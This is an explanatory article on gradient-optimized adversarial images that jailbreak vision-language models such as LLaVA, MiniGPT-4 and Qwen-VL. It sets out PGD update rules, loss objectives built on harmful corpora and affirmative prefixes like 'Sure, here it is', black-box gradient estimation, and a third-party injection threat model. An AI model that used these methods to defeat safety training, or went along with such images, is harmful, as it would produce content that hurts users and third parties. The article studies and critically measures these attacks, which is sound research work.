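# Gradient-optimized adversarial images that jailbreak vision-language models

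## Vision-language models, safety training and adversarial examples

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text as input and writes text. Familiar examples are assistants that answer questions about a photograph or a screenshot. Developers train these assistants to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with a violent crime. An input that gets a safety-trained model to comply anyway is called a jailbreak. People wrote the early jailbreaks by hand, as a kind of social engineering. To make an adversarial image that jailbreaks a model, someone with a copy of the model calculates how each pixel affects the model's next words, then changes the pixels until the refusals stop. Researchers first published such attacks on vision-language models in 2023.

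### From pixels to words

*Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li et al., 2023) introduced LLaVA, an open model with three parts that many later open models share. A vision encoder turns the image into vectors, or lists of numbers. A connector, which is a small set of layers, maps these vectors into the input space of the language backbone. The backbone, a language model first trained on text alone, writes the answer.

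LLaVA-1.5, the improved version of LLaVA, for example, takes an image of 336 by 336 pixels (Liu, Li and colleagues, *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2023). Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255, so the model receives 338,688 numbers. Its vision encoder is a version of CLIP, a network trained on pairs of images and captions. The encoder divides the image into a 24 by 24 grid of 576 square patches, each 14 pixels wide (*Don't Ask the LLM*, 2026). It flattens each patch into one list of numbers and multiplies it by a learned matrix (Vo, *From Pixels to Prompts*, 2026). Layers of self-attention then mix information between patches, so each final vector carries some information about both its own patch and the rest of the picture.

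The connector then transforms the encoder's output, Z. In the original LLaVA, it multiplied Z by a single learned matrix W to produce H = W·Z. LLaVA-1.5 uses a two-layer network instead. In the seven-billion-parameter version, this network turns vectors of 1,024 numbers into vectors of 4,096, according to *OnceSelect* (2026).

The figure of 4,096 comes from the backbone. Software cuts the text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and looks up a vector for each one, called its embedding, which has 4,096 numbers in this backbone. The connector's output vectors are called visual tokens because they have the same length, so the backbone can process them in one sequence with the user's words. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes the same arrangement in Qwen2.5-VL, a more recent open model, where the image vectors go into the context exactly as word embeddings do. Unlike a text token,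 which has to come from a fixed vocabulary, a visual token can shift by tiny amounts as the pixels shift, and the attack depends on this difference.

From this sequence the backbone computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary to come next. The software picks one, appends it and runs the backbone again. For an image x, a question q and an answer y made of L tokens, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

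p(y | x, q) = p(y₁ | x, q) · p(y₂ | x, q, y₁) · … · p(y_L | x, q, y₁, …, y_{L−1})

A vision-language model computes the probability of any given answer from the pixel values using only differentiable arithmetic. A computer can therefore calculate how that probability would change if one pixel became slightly redder. The gradient is the collection of these derivatives over all pixels.

The design is still in use. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) lists an encoder, a connector and a language model. However, its connector compresses each two-by-two block of vectors into one visual token, and the encoder also feeds several of the language model's layers directly. Early-fusion models, which learn images and text together in one shared vocabulary from the start, have no separate connector.

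### Safety training and refusals

A language model that has only been pretrained continues text in the style of the internet text it learned from. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) write in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* that such a model follows instructions poorly, because internet text contains few examples of instructions with answers, and that it reproduces the bias and profanity in its training data.

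Developers correct this with two main kinds of further training. In instruction tuning, they train the model on instructions paired with good answers, which makes those answers more probable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's judgements of outputs. The version in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) starts with supervised fine-tuning on examples. A second network, the reward model, then learns to predict which of several outputs people prefer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. If people rate a refusal above instructions for arson, the model becomes more likely to refuse such requests.

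In a LLaVA-style model, most of the safety training happened before the model processed any images. Liu and colleagues trained only LLaVA's connector on 595,000 image-text pairs, then trained the connector and the backbone together on 158,000 conversations, descriptions and reasoning exercises about pictures. They kept the vision encoder frozen throughout. This training taught the model to describe pictures, and any caution it had came from the backbone. This is even clearer in MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP, two other open models from 2023, because their developers froze the backbone. Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, point out that without an image these two models are identical to Vicuna, the text-only model inside them. Vicuna learned its refusals from conversations collected from ChatGPT.

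A refusal usually states briefly that the model will not help, then gives a reason. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) prescribes that order for the safety examples it restructures. Refusals also tend to open with stock phrases. For *From Threat to Tool* (2025), researchers gave models from three families 2,000 harmful prompts and tallied the first five tokens of the safe responses. LLaMA-3.1 tended to open with "I can't", Qwen with "I'm sorry", and Mistral with "It's important to note". Some newer models refuse less bluntly. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a training method, used for OpenAI's GPT-5, that rewards a model for helping as far as it safely can, for instance with a partial answer that leaves out actionable details.

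This training makes refusals likely and compliance unlikely, but the model can still comply because no separate mechanism inside the network blocks those answers. Qi and colleagues also treated refusal as a matter of probability. For their illustrations, they sampled 100 outputs per instruction and counted the share that were refusals. An attacker who can shift the model's output probabilities can therefore lower that share.

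### A decade of adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input deliberately constructed to make a neural network err. Carlini and colleagues trace the research to papers from 2013 and 2014, and much of the early work concerned image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed list of labels. An attacker computes the gradient of a label's probability with respect to the pixels, then changes the pixels slightly to raise or lower it. The standard procedure, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeats such small steps while keeping the image within a permitted range. A change that a person can hardly see is typically enough to make an accurate classifier output the label the attacker chose.

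Defences against adversarial examples have a poor record. Adversarial training adds such examples to the training data, while certification methods try to prove that no change below a given size can alter the label. In 2023, Qi and colleagues still called the problem open after a decade of study, and they expected both defences to fit vision-language models badly. The defences require too much computation at the scale of large language models, and most are designed for models that choose from a short list of labels, whereas chatbots produce open-ended text. They are also designed for small changes to an image, but someone jailbreaking a model on their own computer has no reason to keep the change small.

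Qi and colleagues published shortly before Carlini and colleagues, and the two groups had different aims. Carlini's group wanted to know whether safety training holds up against worst-case inputs at all, and they could construct such inputs far more easily with images than with text. Qi's group was worried about the rush to add vision to language models. They argued that an attacker who controls a language model's output can cause many more kinds of harm than one who attacks a classifier, where the worst outcome is a wrong label.

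### Two attackers, and what they need

Carlini and colleagues distinguish two people who might want such an input. One is a malicious user who wants text that the developer has trained the model to withhold. This user controls both the image and the words in their message, and the image can look like television static because nobody else has to be fooled.

The other possible attacker is a malicious third party. The user is honest and has an assistant that processes material from strangers, such as a program that reads and writes the user's email. The attacker plants an input in that material to take over the assistant, for example to make it send private messages elsewhere. This attacker has a harder job because the picture may have to pass as ordinary and has to work with whatever the user types. Carlini and colleagues thought their attacks would probably be practical in both settings, although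 their experiments mostly measured worst-case behaviour and did not simulate either attacker.

Both attackers need white-box access, meaning possession of the model's weights, to compute the gradient of the answer's probability with respect to the pixels. Companies that sell access to closed models return answers but don't release the weights, so their customers can't compute this gradient. The direct attack can therefore be run only on models with published weights, such as LLaVA and MiniGPT-4. Against a closed model, the attacker has to rely on transfer, which means optimizing the image on an open model and hoping that it also works on the closed one.

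Work published in 2026 on closed models mostly uses methods other than gradient optimization. *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) tested six frontier models, four of them closed, with images that convey a forbidden request through their meaning and need no gradients. Attacks that assume no access to the model's internals are also more common in the wider literature. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) tabulated 65 studies, of which 36 assume no such access and 16 assume white-box access.

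### Attack success rate and its judges

Nearly every result in this field is an attack success rate, the fraction of attacks that a judge rules successful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, define a judge as a function J that takes a response and the original request and returns 1 or 0. Their analysis concerns attacks by prompting, but the arithmetic for an image is the same. If the model gives responses R₁ to Rₙ when someone pairs the image with requests P₁ to Pₙ, then

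attack success rate = (1/n) · [J(R₁, P₁) + … + J(Rₙ, Pₙ)]

Chouldechova and colleagues stress that J is only a stand-in, often a highly imperfect one, for whether each response actually breaks the rules.

Qi and colleagues judged responses by hand, reading ten sampled responses to each of 40 harmful instructions, or 400 texts for every image they tried. That is about the most that is practical to read by hand, so most larger tests automate the judging.

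The simplest automatic judge is a keyword list. Carlini and colleagues searched the output for the toxic phrase they were trying to elicit. In their experiments on text attacks, this search counted as a success a response in which Vicuna swore at the user, then explained that it was joking and offered to help. Other keyword judges search for stock refusals and count every response without one as a jailbreak, even if it is gibberish. Their accuracy also depends on the model family, because a list that contains "I can't" and "I'm sorry" will miss a refusal phrased as "It is important to".

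Toxicity classifiers are networks that score how offensive a text is. Qi and colleagues applied two, Perspective API and Detoxify, to the model's continuations of 1,225 prompts from a public collection. They counted a continuation as toxic on an attribute, such as profanity or threat, if its score for that attribute exceeded 0.5. This method measures abusive language well enough, but it could miss politely worded instructions for making something dangerous.

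Language-model judges can, in principle, assess a response's content. Azulay and colleagues had three of them rate each response as refusal, misunderstanding, partial compliance or full compliance. All three agreed in 84.3% of 3,975 cases, and few of the disagreements were between refusal and full compliance. Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, though. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), which tested text-only attacks, found that language-model judges tended to mark safe responses as unsafe.

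The number of attempts matters as much as the judge. Azulay and colleagues count a request as a success if any of five responses complies fully. If a model complies 20% of the time on a single try and the tries are independent, the success rate over five tries is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, with no change in the model or the attack. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) rightly treats choices about attempts as a separate problem from the judge's accuracy, since a perfect judge would not fix them.

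### The clean-image baseline

Safety-trained models also comply with harmful requests even without an attack. The clean-image baseline is the success rate when an ordinary picture replaces the adversarial one, with the same requests and the same judge. In Qi and colleagues' trials with a benign image, MiniGPT-4 produced the harmful content 50.1% of the time for violence and crime and 48.9% of the time for disinformation. On the toxicity prompts, the baseline was 34.8% for MiniGPT-4 and 9.2% for a LLaVA model whose backbone, LLaMA-2-Chat, was trained with both instruction tuning and RLHF.

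Two attacks with the same reported success rate can differ greatly in how much they weaken a model's refusals. Suppose two models each comply with 60 of 100 harmful requests when given an adversarial image, so that a table would list both attacks at 60%. With an ordinary photograph, Model A complied with 50 requests, so the attack added ten, a fifth of the 50 it used to refuse. That increase could be due to chance, since the standard error of the difference is about seven percentage points if the two runs are treated as independent samples. Model B complied with only three requests with the ordinary photograph, so the attack added 57 of the 97 it used to refuse, an increase too large to be due to chance.

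Across the eight systems that Maple and colleagues tested, the average rate of unsafe responses was 18.65% under attack and 11.08% without any attack, so more than half of the rate under attack was present without it. Three of the systems gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than they did to the plain requests. Subtracting the rate without an attack also cancels some of the judge's errors, because a judge that wrongly flags harmless answers will do so in both conditions.

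## How an adversarial image is computed

An attacker computes an adversarial image by adjusting its pixels until the model gives a high probability to a chosen target text, such as the opening words of an answer it would normally refuse to give. The model's weights, which training would adjust, stay fixed. The method is projected gradient descent, which is also used against image classifiers, with a text in place of the label. Each step runs the image and the prompt through the model, measures how improbable the target text is, calculates how each pixel affects that number, changes every pixel slightly to make the text more probable, and pulls back any pixel that has changed too much. The process often takes hundreds or thousands of steps.

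### Scoring the target text

Let x be the image, with pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, q the prompt, and y* the target text, made of K tokens. The number to push down is the loss, here the average cross-entropy of the target tokens. Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026), in *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, write it in this form:

L(x) = −(1/K) · [log p(y*₁ | x, q) + log p(y*₂ | x, q, y*₁) + … + log p(y*_K | x, q, y*₁, …, y*_{K−1})]

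The probability of the whole target text is the product of the p values. The loss is zero if the model is certain of every token, and it grows without limit as any token's probability approaches zero. Suppose a target has three tokens with probabilities 0.01, 0.5 and 0.9. The loss is about 1.80, most of it from the first token. If the attack raises the three probabilities to 0.9, 0.9 and 0.95, the loss falls to about 0.09, and the probability of the whole target rises from 0.45% to 77%.

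The formula uses teacher forcing, which means it conditions each token on the earlier target tokens, even if the model would have generated something else. The attacker appends all but the last token of the target text to the prompt, and a single run of the model then gives the probabilities at all K positions. Without teacher forcing, the attacker would have to generate the answer one token at a time and differentiate through every run. Carlini and colleagues give this extra computation as a reason for targeting a short opening rather than the harmfulness of a full answer.

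In real use, the model isn't given the correct earlier tokens, but a low loss can still lead it to write the target. If the software always picks the most probable token, and the target token is the most probable at each of the K positions, the model writes the first target token. It then has the same preceding tokens that teacher forcing assumed for the second, and so on to the end. If the software samples tokens at random, the model may miss the target even when each target token is the most probable. Five tokens with a probability of 0.6 each come out in full only about 8% of the time (0.6⁵), so the attacker has to keep optimizing the image to raise those probabilities.

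Zhang and colleagues use the first case as a stopping rule. Before each update, they stop if every target token is already the most probable one at its position, because further optimization made the model's language worse. Their targets were harmless, as they tried to make Qwen3-VL name an object that was not in the picture. Passing the check did not guarantee success, because they also asked questions that the loss had not covered. When each pixel could change by up to 4/255, the model named the new object, confirmed it and denied the original one for only about 24% of the image pairs, and raising the limit barely helped.

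### From the loss to the pixels

Backpropagation computes the gradient by applying the chain rule backwards from the loss through the language backbone, the connector and the vision encoder to the pixels. Training uses the same calculation to get derivatives for the weights. One backward pass takes a small multiple of the compute needed to run the model once, however many pixels there are. Estimating the gradient by changing one pixel value at a time would take 338,688 extra runs per step for LLaVA-1.5.

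Every operation from the pixels to the output scores has to be differentiable, including the resizing and rescaling that software applies to a picture before it reaches the encoder. Carlini and colleagues therefore built a fully differentiable version of each model. For the same reason, Zhang and colleagues rewrote the preprocessing of each model they tested.

The update is then

x_{t+1} = Π( x_t − α · sign(∇ₓL(x_t)) )

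where x_t is the image after t steps, ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and α is the step size. The sign function replaces each derivative with +1 or −1 (or 0 if it is exactly zero). The minus sign makes the loss go down, so a pixel gets brighter if brightening it would lower the loss and darker otherwise.

Taking the sign discards the size of each derivative, so even a pixel with a tiny derivative moves by the full step. This helps the attacker because the limit usually applies to each pixel separately, and each such move adds to the predicted drop in the loss. Among all changes of at most α per pixel, the sign step gives the largest predicted drop, which is α times the sum of the absolute derivatives. With 338,688 values, an average absolute derivative of 0.001 and a step of 2/255, the predicted drop is about 2.7, more than the whole loss in the three-token example.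 The prediction holds only for small changes, because the gradient changes as the image does, so the attacker recomputes the gradient after every step.

Π is the projection, which returns the image to the permitted set. For a single pixel value z_i it is

Π(z)_i = min( max(z_i, x₀,ᵢ − ε, 0), x₀,ᵢ + ε, 1 )

Here x₀ is the starting image and ε is the perturbation budget, the most that any pixel value may differ from its value in x₀. The bounds 0 and 1 keep the result a valid image. An attacker who doesn't care what the image looks like can drop the ε limit and keep only these bounds.

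Some attacks replace the projection. Rahmatullaev, Druzhinina and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs*, add ε · tanh(w) to the image and optimize w. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, no value can change by more than ε, so no projection is needed. *JaiLIP* (2025) instead adds the mean squared change of the pixels to the loss as a penalty. This sets no hard limit, so one pixel can change a lot if the others change little.

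### A toy example with three pixels

Suppose a grey image has three pixels, the budget is 8/255 and the step size is 2/255. On the 0 to 255 scale, each pixel moves by 2 levels per step and can end up at most 8 levels from its starting value. Pixel A starts at 100, and brightening it always lowers the loss. Pixel B starts at 3, and darkening it always lowers the loss. Pixel C starts at 200, and its gradient changes sign during the optimization.

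| Step | Pixel A | Pixel B | Pixel C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 3 | 200 |
| 1 | 102 | 1 | 202 |
| 2 | 104 | 0 (clipped from −1) | 204 |
| 3 | 106 | 0 (clipped from −2) | 202 |
| 4 | 108 | 0 (clipped from −2) | 204 |
| 5 | 108 (clipped from 110) | 0 (clipped from −2) | 202 |

Pixel A reaches its limit after four steps. The fifth step would take it to 110, but the projection returns it to 108. Pixel B never reaches its limit because its value reaches 0 (black) first. Pixel C's value moves up and down, as happens when a pixel's best direction depends on the other pixels' values.

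Running the loop longer does not make the change bigger once the pixels have reached their limits. Zhang and colleagues allowed up to 500 steps of half a level each, which could move a pixel 250 levels without a limit, but the largest limit they set was 16 levels. The extra steps search for a better combination of changes within the limit.

### Rounding to 8 bits

The loop works with decimal fractions, but an ordinary image file stores each colour value as one of 256 whole levels. After steps of half a level, a value may be 100.5 and must be rounded to 100 or 101. Rounding stays within the budget if the starting image and ε are both whole numbers of levels, but it shifts values by up to half a level in directions unrelated to the gradient. This matters a good deal at a budget of 1/255, where each value can only go down one level, stay the same or go up one.

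Rahmatullaev and colleagues found that the model's answers were very sensitive to the shifts caused by rounding pixel values, and that saving and reloading the image could break the attack. To prevent this, they added a little random noise to the image at every step, with the same standard deviation as the rounding error. If that error is spread evenly between plus and minus half a level, its standard deviation is about 0.29 levels. An image that keeps working under fresh noise at each step doesn't depend on the decimals lost when the file is saved.

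Zhang and colleagues used the unrounded image to decide when to stop optimizing. They then saved the result as a PNG, which loses nothing beyond the rounding, and scored only the model's answers to the saved file. A success rate measured on unrounded values would apply to an image that nobody could send as an ordinary file.

### Why a short target can be enough

An attacker who wants a page of forbidden text can optimize the image for just the beginning of the answer. Carlini and colleagues did this, having found that a model that begins with harmful output continues to produce it without further help. In ordinary text, too, an answer mostly continues as it began.

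Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) measured this tendency in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. They took 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a written refusal and a written harmful answer, and recorded the probability that the base models Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, before safety training, gave to each next token of those texts. For both refusals and harmful answers, the probability rose sharply after the first few tokens and then stayed much higher, around 0.5. That is high for a single token, since several other words would often fit just as well.

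*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, a 2024 paper on text-only models, concluded that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. Lyu and colleagues used the result to explain why. They argue that a base model can already finish a refusal once it has begun one, so training has little to correct in the later tokens and the gradient comes mainly from the first few. An image that gets the model past those first tokens has therefore got past the part of the answer that safety training changed most.

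Lyu and colleagues' proof assumes that the later tokens have probabilities close to 1. With cross-entropy loss, the gradient on the correct token's logit is proportional to 1 − p, where p is that token's probability, so at p = 0.5 it is still about half its maximum. They acknowledge that their measurements support only a weaker version of the assumption. The argument explains why training favors the early tokens, but not why there would be no learning at all on the later ones.

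Models are also vulnerable after the opening of a response. Lyu and colleagues inserted a short harmful phrase in the middle of a refusal, and the models could continue from it even after a long stretch of refusal. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) also reports that models keep going once they have begun a harmful answer. Yet the models' internal vectors separate harmful answers from harmless ones more cleanly as the answer grows, at least when researchers insert special tokens and read the vectors there. A model can therefore keep writing harmful text even when researchers can identify the text as harmful from the model's internal vectors.

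However, a model can begin with a short, agreeable phrase and still give a safe answer. Rahmatullaev and colleagues forced four vision-language models to begin their answers with "Sure, here it is" and let them continue freely. On a benchmark of harmful requests, the share of unsafe answers rose from 2.9% to 14.7% for Llama-3.2-Vision, from 3.4% to 16.0% for Qwen2-VL, from 1.9% to 40.1% for Phi-3.5-Vision and from 18.5% to 45.3% for LLaVA-1.5. Most answers from every model were still safe. The openings that Carlini and colleagues aimed for were already harmful, so how well a short target works depends on what it contains.

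### The 2023 demonstration

Carlini and colleagues ran the loop on LLaVA, two versions of MiniGPT-4, and LLaMA Adapter, an open model that feeds image information into the language model's internal layers. Each attack started from an image whose pixels were drawn independently at random. The prompts came from a public collection of conversations with an assistant, and the targets from an existing list of toxic phrases. They set no practical limit on ε, used a step size of 0.2, and stopped when the attack succeeded or after 500 steps.

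The attack succeeded on every model with every prompt. The images ended up close to the static they had started from, although nothing in the set-up required this.

The researchers scored the answers with the same phrase search they used in their text experiments. When the model always outputs its most probable token, this is a fair test of whether an image can control what the model writes first. A clean-image baseline would hardly change the result, since a chatbot is very unlikely to answer an ordinary question with a particular insult.

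The search does not measure how harmful the answer is. A model that writes the phrase and then retracts it, as Vicuna did in the text experiments, scores the same as one that continues for a paragraph. Eliciting a swear word also does not establish that the model would carry out a dangerous request, or do it competently. Carlini and colleagues offer only individual examples on that question. When asked for a nasty letter to a neighbour, a model wrote a mild complaint without the attack and a stream of abuse with the adversarial image. When asked how to escape punishment for a murder, the attacked model stopped refusing but gave poor advice, which the researchers attributed to the model's weakness. The 100% is therefore strong evidence that safety training did not stop an image from determining the model's first words, but much weaker evidence about the rest of the answer.

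### Estimating the gradient from loss values

Guan, Jin and Wang (2026), in *Crafting Adversarial Inputs for Large Vision-Language Models Using Black-Box Optimization*, tried the same kind of attack without backpropagation. Their method, ZO-SPSA, draws a random number Δ_i for every pixel value, shifts the whole image slightly along this random pattern and then slightly against it, and compares the two losses:

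ĝ_i = [L(x + hΔ) − L(x − hΔ)] / (2hΔ_i)

Here ĝ_i is the estimated derivative for pixel value i, and h is a small constant, 0.0001 in most of the experiments. The loop then takes the sign, steps and clips as before.

Each round yields very little information because only the sign of the difference between the two losses is kept. That difference is a single number shared by all pixels, so its sign determines only whether the image should move along the random pattern of brighter and darker changes or along the opposite pattern. Backpropagation gives a separate derivative for every pixel. For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, and assuming that all the true derivatives are equally large, the chosen pattern would match the true signs at about 50.1% of the values on average. It would lower the loss by roughly one six-hundredth as much as an exact step.

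Qi and colleagues ran 5,000 steps of PGD with exact gradients, using eight target sentences at a time. Guan and colleagues used 50,000 iterations. The table compares the two attacks for images with no limit on ε. Success is the share of answers to the toxicity prompts that Perspective API flagged on at least one attribute.

| | MiniGPT-4 | LLaVA | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, exact gradients | 32 GB | 62 GB | 38 GB |
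| Memory, estimated gradients | 16 GB | 30 GB | 29 GB |
| Time, exact gradients | 9 hours | 6 hours | 3 hours |
| Time, estimated gradients | 55 hours | 48 hours | 22 hours |
| Toxic answers, clean image | 34.8% | 9.2% | 34.2% |
| Toxic answers, exact gradients | 66.0% | 50.6% | 55.7% |
| Toxic answers, estimated gradients | 54.1% | 60.1% | 64.0% |

The cost figures are easy to interpret. Exact gradients need more memory, because backpropagation has to keep the intermediate results of the whole network, and they finish six to eight times sooner. (The running text of the paper gives 5 hours for ZO-SPSA on MiniGPT-4, apparently a slip for the 55 in its table.)

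The success figures are harder to believe. A crude estimate of the gradient did worse than the exact gradient on MiniGPT-4, as expected, but better on the other two models. The gap on LLaVA was even wider with a budget of 16/255, at 61.4% for the estimate and 30.3% for the exact gradient. This is possible, because low loss is not the same as toxic output. But LLaVA's rate stayed between 61.4% and 61.6% whichever of the three models Guan and colleagues used to optimize the image, which suggests that the particular pattern hardly mattered. In another test, on MiniGPT-4 with a smaller h, the toxic share was 54.0% after 10,000 iterations but 36.0% after 30,000, close to the clean-image rate. The losses also fluctuated within a band instead of falling steadily. Random noise of the same size would be a useful control.

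The baseline is also a problem, because Guan and colleagues seem to have taken their clean-image figures for MiniGPT-4 from Qi and colleagues. The two sets match to the decimal, including the error margins. They seem to have done the same for the 40 harmful instructions, although Qi and colleagues judged the answers by hand and Guan and colleagues used GPT-4o. On those instructions the two attacks on MiniGPT-4 scored fairly close overall, with the attack that used estimated gradients between 23 points behind and 16 points ahead, depending on the category and the budget. Part of the difference could come from the change of judge.

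Guan and colleagues' method works without the model's weights, but at every step it needs the value of L, the probability the model gives to a text the attacker chose. They describe it as a black-box attack that needs only inputs and outputs, but a chat service that returns only its written answer doesn't supply L. They ran their experiments on open models, where anyone with enough memory could have computed the exact gradient.

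## What the image is optimized to make the model say

An attacker wants the model to answer harmful requests, but that aim is hard to express as a loss. For a request q and an image x, the ideal loss would be

L_ideal(x) = −log Σ_{y ∈ Y(q)} p(y | x, q)

where Y(q) is the set of all answers that fulfil the request. Lowering this loss raises the combined probability of those answers, whatever their wording. Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrefix*, define this ideal for text-only models and call it impractical, because Y(q) contains far too many possible texts to add up. Attackers therefore minimize a substitute that a computer can evaluate. The difficulty is that a substitute can reach a very low value while the model still gives no useful answer.

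### A small harmful corpus with no request attached

Qi and colleagues chose 66 derogatory sentences about one gender, one race and humanity as a whole, and searched for the image that made all of them as probable as possible:

L_corpus(x) = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x) + … + log p(y₆₆ | x)]

The formula contains no request, so the model receives only the image during optimization. Because there are no training requests, the image can't depend on their wording. The attacker adds a request later, when using the image.

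Qi and colleagues took the idea from prompt tuning, which adapts a language model to a task by optimizing a few input vectors while leaving the model's weights unchanged. This can work about as well as retraining the model, even with few examples. An image also reaches the language backbone as a short series of vectors (32 in MiniGPT-4), so Qi and colleagues call the two procedures technically identical. In their view, the 66 sentences are examples of a "jailbroken mode", and the image adapts the model to that mode.

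The analogy with prompt tuning makes it plausible that 66 sentences could be enough. But optimizing the image to make the model produce insults also made the model comply more often with requests on subjects the corpus did not cover. The analogy is less helpful in explaining this, since prompt tuning normally uses examples of the target task.

Because the loss sums over all 66 sentences, making only one of them likely doesn't minimize it. Their probabilities all depend on the same input, so they can't add up to more than 1. The loss is lowest when each sentence has a probability of 1/66, which gives an average of log 66, or about 4.2, per sentence, whereas the loss for a single target can fall to zero. At the 66-sentence minimum, the model would output only sentences from the corpus, which is of little use to an attacker. The attack is useful because optimizing the image toward that minimum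 also makes other harmful text more probable.

This objective does nothing to keep the model on the subject of the request. *White-box Multimodal Jailbreaks Against Large Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) found that the objective weakens the model's adherence to instructions. In the paper's example, a user asks for a computer virus, and the model responds with a hateful diatribe about humans as carriers of the virus, without providing any software.

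Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, tested Qwen2-VL with an image optimized on the derogatory corpus. A language model judged whether each response satisfied the request. Qwen2-VL satisfied 3 of 315 harmful requests with the image and 58 without any attack, so by this measure the image made it safer. This result is consistent with the model ranting instead of answering. The toxicity classifiers that Qi and colleagues used would count such a rant as a successful attack.

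Some newer work, such as *Jailbreak Connectivity* (2026), still optimizes the image without any text input, so the attack has to work through the image alone. The optimization target is a distribution of harmful outputs.

### Making the model agree

The other common approach includes requests in the optimization and targets only the opening of the answer. With N training requests and one affirmative prefix a, such as "Sure, here it is", the loss is

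L_prefix(x) = −[log p(a | x, q₁) + … + log p(a | x, q_N)]

Rahmatullaev and colleagues used 100 harmless and 50 harmful questions, drawing one at random at each step. The target is the same for every question, so the image has to produce agreement regardless of what is asked, and the attacker hopes this will extend to new questions. Using a prefix also means that nobody has to write a harmful answer as the target. *DIVA* (2026) applies a fixed set of such phrases to diffusion vision-language models, which fill in masked words over several passes instead of writing from left to right.

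A more specific prefix restates the request. Niu, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking Attack against Multimodal Large Language Model*, paired each request q_i with its own target a_i, made of "Sure, here is" and the content of the request:

L_restate(x) = −[log p(a₁ | x, q₁) + … + log p(a_N | x, q_N)]

One image was optimized over 25 pairs of a request and a target reply that agrees and names the request's subject. The right words differ from request to request, so no fixed string satisfies the loss. The image has to make the model agree and then copy the subject from the user's message, which may be why it could work for other messages. Once the model has copied the subject, the natural continuation is the requested content.

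In *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024) measured how much the wording of the prefix matters. They attacked Chameleon, an early-fusion model, optimizing a separate image for 500 steps for each of 80 harmful requests. Chameleon converts images into discrete tokens, which blocks the gradient, so they trained two smooth approximations of this conversion and left them on during the test. The table gives the attack success rate with each approximation. Without an attack, the rate was 2.5%.

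| Text made more probable | Text made less probable | Embedding approximation | One-hot approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | none | 18.8% | 13.8% |
| "Sure" plus context | none | 70.0% | 71.3% |
| "Sure" plus context | "I", as the start of a refusal | 66.3% | 44.3% |

"Context" means a long opening that refers to the request, much like the targets of Niu and colleagues. With the embedding approximation, adding it raised the number of successful attacks from 15 to 56 out of 80, far more than chance could explain. But this target is both longer and more specific than "Sure". The table doesn't include a long prefix that leaves out the request, such as "Sure, I can help you with that", so the results don't separate the effect of length from the effect of specificity.

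In the last row, Rando and colleagues also lowered the probability of a refusal. For a single request, the loss is then

L(x) = p(refusal prefix | x, q) − p(affirmative prefix | x, q)

Penalizing "I" as the first token did not help. The drop from 70.0% to 66.3% amounts to three requests and could be chance, but the drop from 71.3% to 44.3% is too large for that. The penalty may add little because the probabilities of all possible first tokens add up to 1, so making "Sure" nearly certain already makes "I" improbable. It also discourages openings that aren't refusals, since "I" can begin an offer of help.

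### Agreement without an answer

An image can overfit to its target, so that the model opens with exactly the words the attacker chose but then refuses, changes the subject or stops. *An Optimizable Suffix Is Worth A Thousand Templates* (2024) mentions this problem in text attacks, and Zhu and colleagues studied it in detail. They ran 800 attacks on four text-only models using GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), a gradient-guided search for a string of tokens that jailbreaks a model when added to a request. The target was the restating prefix. They labelled every response by hand and counted it as a success only if it was complete, on topic, detailed and realistic.

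About 90% of the attacks failed on each model. When an attack failed, Llama-2 mostly refused outright, while Gemma-2 almost always gave an incomplete or unfaithful response, such as repeating the request and stopping, or turning it into a joke. Attacks that reached a lower loss produced fewer direct refusals but more incomplete or unfaithful responses, so the overall failure rate stayed above 80%.

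Zhu and colleagues then skipped the optimization and wrote the prefix into the model's answer themselves, which is equivalent to a loss of zero. When the model continued from there, direct refusals disappeared, but the success rate was not much higher than under the attack. A better optimizer would therefore not have solved the problem, because the target prefix was a poor substitute for a harmful answer.

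They also found that the usual prefix is harder to elicit than it needs to be. Llama-3 tends to start with "Here" rather than "Sure", and GCG reached lower losses and higher success rates when the target began with "Here". This second problem should matter less for images, because an attacker can adjust them more finely than text. The first problem, that a model can follow a forced opening with harmless text, applies to both.

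Models attacked with images can also begin by agreeing and then give a safe answer. In the test described in the previous section, Rahmatullaev and colleagues forced four vision-language models to begin with "Sure, here it is", and most answers remained safe. Wang and colleagues show an example of an image attack with an affirmative target, where the user asks for a message encouraging self-harm. The model begins affirmatively, then writes a supportive message urging the reader to seek help.

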